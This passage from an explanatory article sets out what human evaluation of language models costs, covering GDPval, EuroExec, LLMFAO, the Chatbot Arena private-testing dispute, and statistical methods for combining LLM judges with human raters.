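| Training and workshops for the students | 15 | $1,500 | $100 |
| Judging the responses | 163 | $6,528 | $40 |
| Total | 218 | $10,528 | $48 |

The researchers spent 38 percent of the money on preparation. They trained seven students but excluded one from the final results for quality reasons. The other six judged 4,100 responses, about a tenth of the 42,230 that the models wrote.

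The main phase produced 4,924 judgments, averaging about two minutes each. That is very quick for giving a response ten scores and five yes/no answers and highlighting passages to support the scores. If the students had needed five minutes per judgment, the judging would have cost over $16,000.

A sixth model would add about $1,300 to the main phase if the same students were still available. If they weren't, the researchers would have to train replacements and check that they used the manual the same way. Badawi and colleagues say the main bottleneck in this kind of work is reliable clinical evaluation, not running the models. They also list six earlier mental-health test sets with known numbers of human-rated responses, ranging from 350 to 2,000.

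Senior specialists can cost far more. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, for tasks that can take several hours. The table shows what 780 three-minute comparisons, or 39 hours of work, would cost at these rates, before fees.

| Raters | Hourly rate | 39 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, Kung and colleagues | $15 (target) | $585 |
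| Screened crowd workers, HREF | $16 | $624 |
| Clinical graduate students, Badawi and colleagues | about $40 | $1,560 |
| Language-processing experts, Qin and colleagues | $59 | $2,300 |
| Clinical experts, Badawi and colleagues | about $63 | $2,440 |
| Oncologists, cited by Unell and colleagues | up to $500 | up to $19,500 |

Qin and colleagues took the $59 from a website's salary data, so it is an estimate of the value of the experts' time rather than what anyone paid them. For *EuroExec*, experts in finance, marketing, business and product development received a monthly stipend based on early-career salaries in their countries. Experts aren't always paid specialist rates, so a budget based only on the oncologists' rates would greatly overstate the cost of most evaluations.

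### GDPval

OpenAI spent far more time on each judgment for GDPval. It selected 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US economic output. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals who had at least four years of experience and averaged 14. Candidates had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

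The professionals wrote tasks from their own jobs and supplied finished work for each. In one example from Patwardhan and colleagues, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into an illustrated guide to booking the club's accommodation. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and each went through an average of five human reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published comparisons use a public subset of 220, five from each occupation.

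Each model did every task three times, and three professionals from the relevant occupation compared each result with the human work. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took just over an hour, so judging one model takes about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Judging the seven models in the first results would have taken about 14,000 hours. This estimate is rough because professionals sometimes ranked more than two pieces of work together, which may have saved time.

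Patwardhan and colleagues say the experts were well paid but don't give a rate. At $59 an hour, judging would have cost about $117,000 per model and $820,000 for all seven. Writing and reviewing the tasks would have added to that cost.

Nine comparisons per task are hard to justify if the aim is only a precise win rate. If instructions and raters vary as much as in the earlier example, one comparison on each of 220 tasks gives a margin of error of 6.6 points. Nine comparisons per task reduce it to 3.8 points at best, because some of them judge the same piece of work again. One comparison on each of the 1,320 tasks would take a third fewer hours and give a margin of 2.7 points. Repeated comparisons also show how consistently a model performs and how far professionals agree, but OpenAI could have learned this by repeating them on only a sample of tasks.

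Four of the seven models were from OpenAI: GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5. The others were Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Professionals rated Claude's work as good as or better than the human work in 47.6 percent of comparisons, the highest share. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* lists 38.8 percent for GPT-5, 34.1 percent for o3 and 12.4 percent for GPT-4o. The article describes these figures as how often the model outperformed the professional, but they include ties.

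The professionals also explained their choices in writing, which showed the researchers why each model lost and what to fix, as votes alone wouldn't have. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. Better prompts, including an instruction to check its layouts, and some changes to the software around the model then raised GPT-5's win rate by about 5 points.

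Later models did much better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* gives GPT-5.2 Thinking 70.9 percent, counting wins and ties, and OpenAI attributes this figure to expert human judges. When Patwardhan and colleagues presented GDPval at a 2026 conference, the best model had reached about 74 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* then reported the following results:

| Model | GDPval, wins or ties |
|---|---|
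| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

With 220 tasks, the differences among OpenAI's four models are probably too small to rank them. Comparing these figures with the first results also depends on whether professionals did the judging. Patwardhan and colleagues say the evaluation is expensive, particularly with expert graders, so they offer an automated grader, which they don't consider a full substitute.

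### How many models get human ratings

*EuroExec* came close to the limit of what a small company can organize. Its 47 experts wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. They had to revise each one until a weaker model met at most 60 percent of the question's checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. Six models then answered the questions, averaging about 7,500 words per response.

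A set of six such responses is as long as a short novel. An expert took around five hours to read a set, give each response five scores, fill in its checklist and rank the six. Two experts did this for every question, so the judging took about 4,130 hours, or 690 hours per model. Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting the researchers' standard for a solved task on 56.9 percent of questions. Mistral Large came last with 18.4 percent.

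The researchers probably judged more questions than the ranking required. When they drew smaller samples from their data, 150 questions were usually enough to separate each model from the next at a strict significance level. Judging that many would have taken 1,500 hours. In the full 4,130 hours, they could have judged about 16 models on 150 questions each, although some of those models would have been closer together and therefore harder to separate. Raters also couldn't sensibly rank 16 reports of that length at once.

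Few studies with human ratings cover even ten models. The table lists several from recent years, with the older *LLMFAO* for contrast.

| Study | Models | Raters | Amount of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) | 13 | More than 736 clinicians | 26,804 comparisons |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) | 10 | 47 volunteers | 29,140 ratings |
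| GDPval, first results (2025) | 7 | Professionals in 44 occupations | About 13,900 comparisons |
| *EuroExec* (2026) | 6 | 47 business experts | More than 4,000 hours |
| Counseling study, Badawi and colleagues (2026) | 5 | Clinical experts and graduate students | 5,324 judgments |
| InFoBench, Qin and colleagues (2024) | 5 | Three language-processing experts | 24 hours |
| *HELM Instruct* (2024) | 4 | Two groups of crowd workers | Four people per response |
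| *LLMFAO* (2023) | 58 | 124 crowd workers | 10,695 judgments |

These studies aren't a random sample, but they fit the claim in *EuroExec* that cost has limited full human evaluation of open-ended tasks to a few recent studies. Cost is probably also one reason the share of papers with human evaluation has fallen.

Cost only partly explains why few models are judged by people. Chatbot Arena can rank dozens of models because its visitors vote without pay, but its organizers can't choose the instructions or screen the voters. The response-drift study also relied on volunteers.

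### How LLMFAO covered 58 models

The blog post *LLMFAO* describes a ranking by paid crowd workers and shows what researchers have to give up to cover many models. The ranking started from a public collection of responses from 70 models to 19 prompts. Removing the coding prompts and some redundant ones left 13 prompts and 58 models.

Comparing all 1,653 possible pairs of 58 models on 13 prompts would take 21,489 comparisons. People judged only 2,139 of these, about 10 percent. For each model and prompt, they judged the three pairs whose responses differed most, measured by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Five people judged each pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula turned their votes into a ranking.

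At a dollar each, the 10,695 judgments would have cost about $10,700, and at the 10 cents that Kung and colleagues paid, about $1,070 before fees. At either price, ranking 58 models would have cost far less than judging one model for GDPval.

The biggest compromise was using only 13 prompts. Given the variation among instructions assumed earlier, that leaves a margin of error of nearly 14 points, however many people judge each pair. A model that happens to know the answer to one more riddle could move up many places. The ranking also doesn't measure coding ability.

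The author acknowledges that the choice of pairs may have left some weak models compared only with each other, because weak models tend to write unusual responses. A model that beats several weak ones can look better than it is when few comparisons connect it to the strong ones. The selection also favored pairs with one long response and one short one, because turning a sentence into a page takes many changes. If the raters preferred long responses, length would have influenced the ranking more than it would have with randomly chosen pairs.

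In *LLMFAO*, GPT-4 came first with a Bradley-Terry score of 0.041, compared with 0.029 for Platypus-2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. At these scores, GPT-4 would win 58 percent of comparisons between the two. GPT-3.5 Turbo, in seventh place, scored 0.026, so Platypus-2 would beat it only 53 percent of the time. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take about 2,100 independent comparisons, but each model appeared in an average of 74 pairs.

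The author also checked the top models' answers by hand. ReMM SLERP, an open model with 13 billion parameters, ranked fourth but failed five of the 13 prompts, while Llama-2-Chat ranked just below it and failed only two. The crowd workers may have rewarded something other than correct answers, or ReMM SLERP may have been compared with weaker models.

*LLMFAO* is therefore consistent with the claim that few models get careful human ratings. Its method is cheap enough to pick out the few models that deserve a larger evaluation, and the same money could have paid for a much better comparison of five models. The ranking covered 58 models but was already out of date when it appeared. The author regretted that it included no Mistral AI models, whose responses were missing from the original collection.

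### Models that nobody has judged

New models often appear faster than people can judge them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 only a week before GPT-5.5, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5*. GDPval's 2,000 hours would take fifty professionals one week of full-time work, but suitable people from all 44 occupations would have to be free at once. *EuroExec* dates from August 2026 and covers six models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) was already comparing two others, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

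*EuroExec* predicts that adding such models will become increasingly difficult. The researchers will gradually lose access to the original experts, and new experts would give different scores, so they would eventually have to repeat the whole study. The raters also ranked the six responses to each question together, so a new model's place in that ranking would be unknown until someone read its responses alongside the old ones.

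Whoever pays for an evaluation also decides which models to include. Four of the six models in the GPT-5.5 table are OpenAI's. Heise online points out that OpenAI gives no results for competing models on several other tests in the same announcement. A university group that finds $600 expensive can't fill these gaps with expert ratings, and a small laboratory with a new model may have to rely on a larger company to include it in an evaluation.

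Languages other than English are easy to leave out for the same reason. Separate results in ten languages would take 7,800 crowd comparisons for one pair of models instead of 780. Researchers would also need to translate or rewrite the instructions, and to recruit and test raters in each language. HREF accepted only native English speakers, as did Kung and colleagues, so their results can't show whether the same model would win in Greek or Swahili. A small language may have too few crowd workers for such a test, whatever the budget.

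For models without human ratings, people use substitutes. Artificial Analysis adapted OpenAI's tasks into its own benchmark, GDPval-AA v2, where GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap means Sol would win about 56 percent of comparisons between the two. The result doesn't show how often professionals would prefer Astra's work to a human's, so it can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 84.9 percent, even though both come from tasks that OpenAI's professionals wrote.

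An LLM judge makes it affordable to compare dozens of models, but as Unell and colleagues point out, researchers still need human judgments to find out whether the judge is reliable. A judge that agreed with people about five models in 2023 may make different mistakes with newer ones, so someone has to pay raters to judge at least some of the new responses.

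## Getting more from a fixed budget

With $780, researchers can buy about 780 judgments from crowd workers or 13 hours of an expert's time. To get more from the same budget, they can have people rate only the most informative items, rely on volunteers, or use an LLM judge to replace or supplement the raters. Each method can distort the result in ways that paying raters to judge a random sample would not.

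### Rating the most informative items

A tie does little to show which of two models is better, but raters spend as long on it as on any other comparison. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023), Boubdir, Kim and colleagues tried to predict ties so that raters could leave them until last. In one example, two models had to write a sentence with the words "kitchen", "sit" and "table". One wrote about a man sitting at a table in a kitchen, and the other wrote "The kitchen sits at the table." With "jump", "pool" and "swimsuit", both models wrote sensible sentences, so a rater would probably have called a tie.

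A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token it chooses. For each prompt, the researchers listed the probabilities behind the two responses, scaled each list to add up to 1, and compared the lists position by position using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢᴬ × log(pᵢᴬ / pᵢᴮ)

Here pᵢᴬ and pᵢᴮ are the two models' scaled probabilities at position i. The result is 0 when the lists are identical and grows as they diverge. The researchers also tried cross-entropy. Raters would then start with the prompts that had the highest values. Both measures compare how sure the models were of their wording, not what the responses mean, so it is a little surprising that they predict ties at all.

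The models had 3 to 12 billion parameters, and up to ten people judged each pair. The table shows how the number of ties among the top 20 percent of prompts differed from the number in a random selection.

| Models compared | Sorted by KL divergence | Sorted by cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Two sizes of Flan-T5 | 54.6% fewer | 51.2% fewer |
| Two sizes of Dolly | 22.4% fewer | 6.8% fewer |
| Flan-T5 and Dolly | 1.4% more | 9.9% fewer |

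The abstract's "up to 54%" is the largest reduction in ties, and it doesn't mean researchers need 54 percent fewer judgments. If 40 percent of comparisons normally end in a tie, halving the ties raises the share with a winner from 60 to 80 percent, so each judgment is a third more likely to produce a winner.

Boubdir and colleagues also report that sorting the prompts produced the right ranking earlier. The evidence for this is weak in the case of the two Dolly models, because they were less than 6 Elo points apart even with all the data. With a gap that small, the better model would win only about 51 percent of comparisons.

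The win rate on the selected prompts is biased because the models differ most on those prompts. Suppose model A wins 70 percent of comparisons on the 200 most dissimilar pairs of responses and 45 percent on the other 800, counting ties as half a win. Its win rate across all 1,000 pairs is 50 percent, but researchers who rate only the first 200 will report 70 percent. Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their method can over-represent some challenges, and they recommend it for deciding what to rate first, not what to exclude.

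Researchers can avoid the bias by giving every instruction a known chance of selection. In this example, they could rate all 200 dissimilar pairs and a random 100 of the other 800, and count each of those 100 eight times. The expected result is then the true 50 percent. A small sample of the similar pairs is often enough because many of them end in ties, so their ratings vary little. But weighting cannot correct the bias if nobody rates any of the 800 similar pairs.

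The method also needs the models' probabilities, which companies often don't release for closed models. *LLMFAO* instead chose pairs by the number of differing characters, which any researcher can count.

### Votes from volunteers

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare model responses for free, work that crowd workers are paid a dollar to do. Chen and colleagues explain that the platform chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. A visitor can continue the conversation with both models before voting. Arena, as the site is now called, counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous, and lets people vote as often as they like.

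This produces far more judgments than any research budget could. By August 21, 2026, the main text ranking covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr News (*رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, 2026). So many votes make very small differences measurable. In October, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first with 1525 ± 9 points from 4,892 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third with 1504 ± 3 from 79,415 votes, according to the Chinese site IT之家 (*Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). The tenth-ranked model had 1494 points, so Gemini would beat it only about 54 percent of the time.

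But the organizers can't screen voters, require them to check facts, or decide what share of prompts should be about law. To find out how much this affects vote quality, Chiang and colleagues had experts judge 160 randomly chosen comparisons that voters had already judged.

| Agreement between | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
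| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Voters and GPT-4 | 75.6% | 75.6% |

When the opponent was Llama, the experts agreed with each other much more often than with the voters. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. When the opponent was GPT-3.5 Turbo, the second expert agreed with the voters slightly more often than with the other expert. So volunteers vote reasonably well, but even millions of votes won't correct an error that most voters overlook. In 2026, according to Mehr News, Arena added a factuality measure that extracts and checks the claims in responses.

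An open ranking can also depend on very few people. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, two visitors' votes decided first place. *Leaderboard Hacking* warns that rankings with open voting and prompting are vulnerable to manipulation.

### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million comparisons and 243 models. They found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The paper discloses that many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and submits models to the site.

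Choosing the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a margin of error of 20 points, the highest score among ten identical models will be about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

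The size of the advantage is disputed, and the paper's own figures are inconsistent. In a summary of its simulation, testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena points out that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes come in. This estimate is plausible for identical versions. The margins of error in the October ranking suggest a margin of 11 or 12 points for 3,000 votes, in which case the best of 50 identical models would score about 13 points too high.

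LMArena also says, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so there was no evidence of a real difference. This doesn't answer the objection, because a company that could hide the lower score would still have gained four places.

New votes also can't correct for a version that a company has adapted to voters' tastes. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly available version to the site and changed its rules. It argues that helping companies find their best model is good. That is true if the public gets the same model and readers remember that "best" means best liked by these voters.

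Some of the other disagreements are smaller than they look. LMArena objects that the researchers credited open models with only 8.8 percent of the data, when the official figure was 40.9 percent. The 8.8 percent covers only fully open-source models. The researchers counted another 29.7 percent for models that have public parameters but aren't fully open, for a total of 38.6 percent.

Singh and colleagues also argue that companies benefit from seeing so many of the site's prompts. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70 percent, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show what voters would have preferred. The experiment still suggests that a model can become better at the kind of prompt Arena's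 visitors write without becoming much better at anything else.

The dispute led to some changes. In the April 30, 2026 version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena promises to publish a list of retired models. If people voted on a model before its release, Arena also marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But companies may still test several versions in private and withdraw them, with no published limit on the number. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a limit, such as three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. A later version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows private testing.

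The volunteers are unpaid, but the ranking is now part of a business. In a press release about new funding, LMArena (2026) says it sells evaluations to AI laboratories and other companies, and that it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, among others. This is a good reason to want the private scores published, though it doesn't show that LMArena favors these companies.

A team with a small budget will probably benefit most from using Arena's results to choose which models to evaluate, and spending its money on evaluating them with instructions that resemble the team's own work. Building a similar site is rarely an option because few projects can attract enough visitors.

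### Replacing raters with an LLM judge

Dubois, Li and colleagues built *AlpacaFarm* (2023) to test ways of training models on human preferences without paying people for every experiment. They prompted language models to choose between responses as crowd workers would. AlpacaEval grew out of the same project, and its developers checked its LLM judge against about 20,000 human judgments. At a dollar each, those judgments would have cost $20,000, enough to compare about 26 pairs of models with 780 judgments per pair. But they only had to be collected once, and anyone can now use the judge for a few dollars.

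Published estimates of the savings vary widely. Accounts of *AlpacaFarm* describe the simulated raters as 45 or 50 times cheaper than people, while a comparison of $14 with $2,000 per thousand labels implies a factor of about 143. Different prices for human work could explain most of this gap. If a thousand machine labels cost $14, a factor of 45 to 50 implies that a human label costs 63 to 70 cents, while the factor of 143 assumes $2. At HREF's price of $1 per judgment, the factor would be 71, and at $59 it would be over 4,000.

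GPT-4 was about as good as one person at predicting what other people would choose. In AlpacaEval's tests, it matched the most common human choice about 69 percent of the time, while individual people matched the most common choice among the others about 66 percent. It was much more accurate at ranking models than at predicting these choices. Adjusting for response length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

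These results are compatible because random errors largely cancel out over many responses, as they did when *HELM Instruct* averaged its scores. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 30 percent of comparisons, regardless of which model deserved to win. If the true win rate is p, the judge will report

0.3 + 0.4p.

With an LLM judge, a true win rate of 60 percent appears as 54 percent, and one of 70 percent appears as 58 percent. The differences look smaller, but the models stay in the right order. Detecting a 54 percent win rate reliably takes about 1,220 comparisons instead of the 195 needed for 60 percent, but the extra comparisons cost only about $14.

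The same judge would be a poor choice for deciding whether a particular answer should go to a patient, because it would be wrong nearly a third of the time. It can also get the ranking wrong if its errors aren't random. Suppose a judge is wrong only 20 percent of the time, but always against A, perhaps because A writes short answers. A's win rate then falls from 60 to 40 percent, and more comparisons will make the wrong result look more certain.

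The published MT-Bench votes are a cheap way to look for such errors, because anyone can test a new judge on the same responses without paying raters. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports about 3,000 votes from 58 human raters, who each judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions. But the responses come from six models that date from 2023, and a judge that can distinguish GPT-4 from LLaMA-13B may not be able to distinguish two of the best current models.

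The reliability of model judges also varies greatly from task to task. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 language models with human judgments on 20 collections of language tasks. Models that agreed well with people on some tasks agreed poorly on others, depending on the property they were judging, whether the human judges were experts, and whether a person or a model had written the text. The researchers conclude that anyone who wants to rely on a model judge should first check it against people on the task in question. A good result on MT-Bench is therefore not enough to justify using the same judge to evaluate medical advice.

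On professional tasks, GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66 percent of the time, 10 points above chance under GDPval's rule for ties. Experts agreed with each other 15 points above chance.

### When an LLM judge can replace a rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a formal way to decide, which they call the alternative annotator test. It requires at least three people to judge the same modest sample of items.

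The researchers leave out one rater at a time. On each item, they check whether the LLM judge or the absent rater is closer to the remaining raters, and count a success for both if they are equally close. Say f is the judge's success rate and h is the rater's. The judge beats that rater if a statistical test shows that

f > h − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the money and time that the judge saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the judge would replace experts and 0.1 when it would replace crowd workers, who cost less. The judge passes if it beats at least half the raters.

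Suppose that on 100 items the judge succeeds 80 times and the absent rater 84 times. The judge is 4 points behind, with a standard error of about 6 points. With an allowance of 0.2, or 20 points, the judge passes, because the true gap is clearly smaller than that. With an allowance of 0.1 it fails, because the true gap could easily be more than 10 points.

The test is a clear improvement on choosing a kappa of 0.6 as the cutoff. At a dollar per judgment, having three crowd workers rate 100 items costs $300. But passing only shows that the judge is about as good as one of these raters on this kind of item. If the raters miss errors, a judge that misses the same errors will pass easily. The test also doesn't detect favoritism toward particular models. A judge could pass the test on a mixture of responses from ten models and still consistently overrate one of them, so researchers should also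 compare its errors on each model separately.

### Correcting the judge with a random sample

Researchers often use human judgments to show that an LLM judge is good enough, then leave them out of the final score. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses both in the score. The LLM judge rates everything, people rate a random sample, and the difference between the two sets of ratings on that sample corrects the total.

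Suppose an LLM judge compares models A and B on 2,000 instructions and prefers A 58 percent of the time. Human raters judge a random 200 of these comparisons, one rater each:

| | Judge chooses A | Judge chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater chooses A | 87 | 13 |
| Rater chooses B | 21 | 79 |

On these 200, the judge chose A 108 times, or 54 percent, while the raters chose A 100 times, or 50 percent. The judge therefore overstated A's win rate by 4 points. Subtracting those 4 points from its overall 58 percent gives a corrected win rate of 54 percent.

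The corrected estimate is higher than the raters' own 50 percent because the sample happened to include slightly more instructions that suited B. The judge preferred A less often on the sample than on the full set, and the correction adjusts for that difference. The correction works even if the judge is heavily biased, as long as people rate a random sample. If researchers send people only the difficult cases without weighting them, the judge's measured error won't apply to the rest.

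Subtracting the full error isn't the most precise method, because some of the judge's variation has nothing to do with what people prefer. A more general formula uses a weight w:

estimate = raters' average + w × (judge's average on everything − judge's average on the sample)

With w = 1, this is the same as subtracting the full error, and with w = 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight is

w = r × (standard deviation of the raters' verdicts / standard deviation of the judge's verdicts),

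where r is the correlation between the two. In the example, r and w are both 0.66, so the estimate is 50 + 0.66 × 4, or 52.7 percent.

| Method | A's win rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge alone, 2,000 comparisons | 58% | 2.2 points, plus an unknown bias |
| Raters alone, 200 comparisons | 50% | 6.9 points |
| Both, full correction | 54% | 5.8 points |
| Both, best weight | 52.7% | 5.4 points |

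With N machine judgments, n human judgments and a variance of σ² in the human verdicts, the variance of the best-weighted estimate is approximately

σ²/N + (1/n − 1/N) × σ²(1 − r²).

As N grows, this approaches σ²(1 − r²)/n, which is the variance when using raters alone multiplied by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.66, which *HELM Instruct* found between GPT-4 and its Mechanical Turk group, reduces the variance to 56 percent of that level. Researchers can then reach the same precision with 44 percent fewer human judgments.

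The correlation of 0.66 in the example came from 83 percent agreement. With two equally common answers and no ties, 66 percent agreement gives a correlation of only 0.32 and saves about 10 percent.

The weight matters most for a poor judge. When the judge has rated many more items than people have, and its verdicts vary as much as theirs, a correlation below 0.5 means that applying the full correction makes the estimate less precise than ignoring the judge. At a correlation of 0.4, the variance rises by up to 20 percent. Kim's savings depend on predicting the raters' verdicts from the judge's, so inserting the judge's raw scores may not produce the same savings.

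### How many human judgments remain

To plan a study, researchers start with n*, the number of human judgments they would need without an LLM judge. Solving Kim's formula for the number they need with one gives

n = (1 − r²) / (1/n* − r²/N).

If n* is 200 and r² is 0.7, people have to judge 65 items when the LLM judge rates 2,000, and 92 when it rates 400. However many items the LLM rates, the number people must judge can't fall below n*(1 − r²), which is 60 here. A poor LLM judge saves very few human judgments. If n* is 100 and r² is 0.1, doubling the machine judgments from 200 to 400 reduces the human ones only from 95 to 92.

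Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on what the raters charge. In the earlier example, 200 human judgments combined with the machine judge give the same precision as about 330 human judgments alone, so the method saves about 130. At a dollar each, that saves $130, minus $28 for the machine judgments if they cost $14 per thousand. With professionals who charge $59 an hour and need an hour for each comparison, it saves about $7,700. But the method also requires 2,000 instructions instead of 330. If experts have to write them, as they did for GDPval, the extra instructions could cost more than the method saves on judgments.

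Researchers can save a little more by sending people more of the items on which the judge is unreliable. In Kim's example, the judge rates 500 items of each of two kinds, with an r² of 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. To match 200 human judgments, people need to rate 94 items, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. By the same formula, a uniform random sample would need 101. The saving can reach 12.9 percent when the judge is good at one kind and nearly useless at the other, but it is barely 2 percent with r² values of 0.6 and 0.3. For most studies, a uniform sample is simpler and nearly as good.

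All of these calculations require an estimate of r before the main study begins. If a small pilot overestimates r by chance, the researchers will hire too few raters, so Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low estimate.

Unell and colleagues developed Metric Match to estimate a judge's reliability with fewer human judgments. Their program first has several other language models score every item and calculates how closely the judge agrees with them. It then draws 20 random samples and keeps the one on which this agreement is closest to that on the full set. People rate only that sample. The idea is that a sample typical of how models agree with one another will probably also be typical of how the judge agrees with people.

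In tests on 15 datasets, Metric Match reduced the average error by 18.7 percent compared with a random sample, and researchers needed 32.5 percent fewer human judgments for the same accuracy. In one medical case, the estimated saving was $1,041.67. The advantage was smaller when the question was only whether a judge was reliable enough to use, with Metric Match doing better than random selection about 65 percent of the time.

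Metric Match estimates how far to trust a judge, not which model is better. Unell and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for a smaller average error, so the sample the method chooses isn't safe to use for the correction described above. Researchers who use Metric Match to plan a study should draw a new random sample for the main evaluation.

Kim's method treats human judgments as the standard, so the corrected score estimates how the same kind of raters would have judged the full set. The correction can make the result worse if the raters miss problems that the judge detects. In Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors, GPT-4 lowered its scores for major factual mistakes far more than crowd workers did. Correcting GPT-4 to match them would have removed most of its penalty for false statements. When accuracy matters, 65 judgments from experts who check the facts are probably a better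 use of the budget than several hundred from people who don't.
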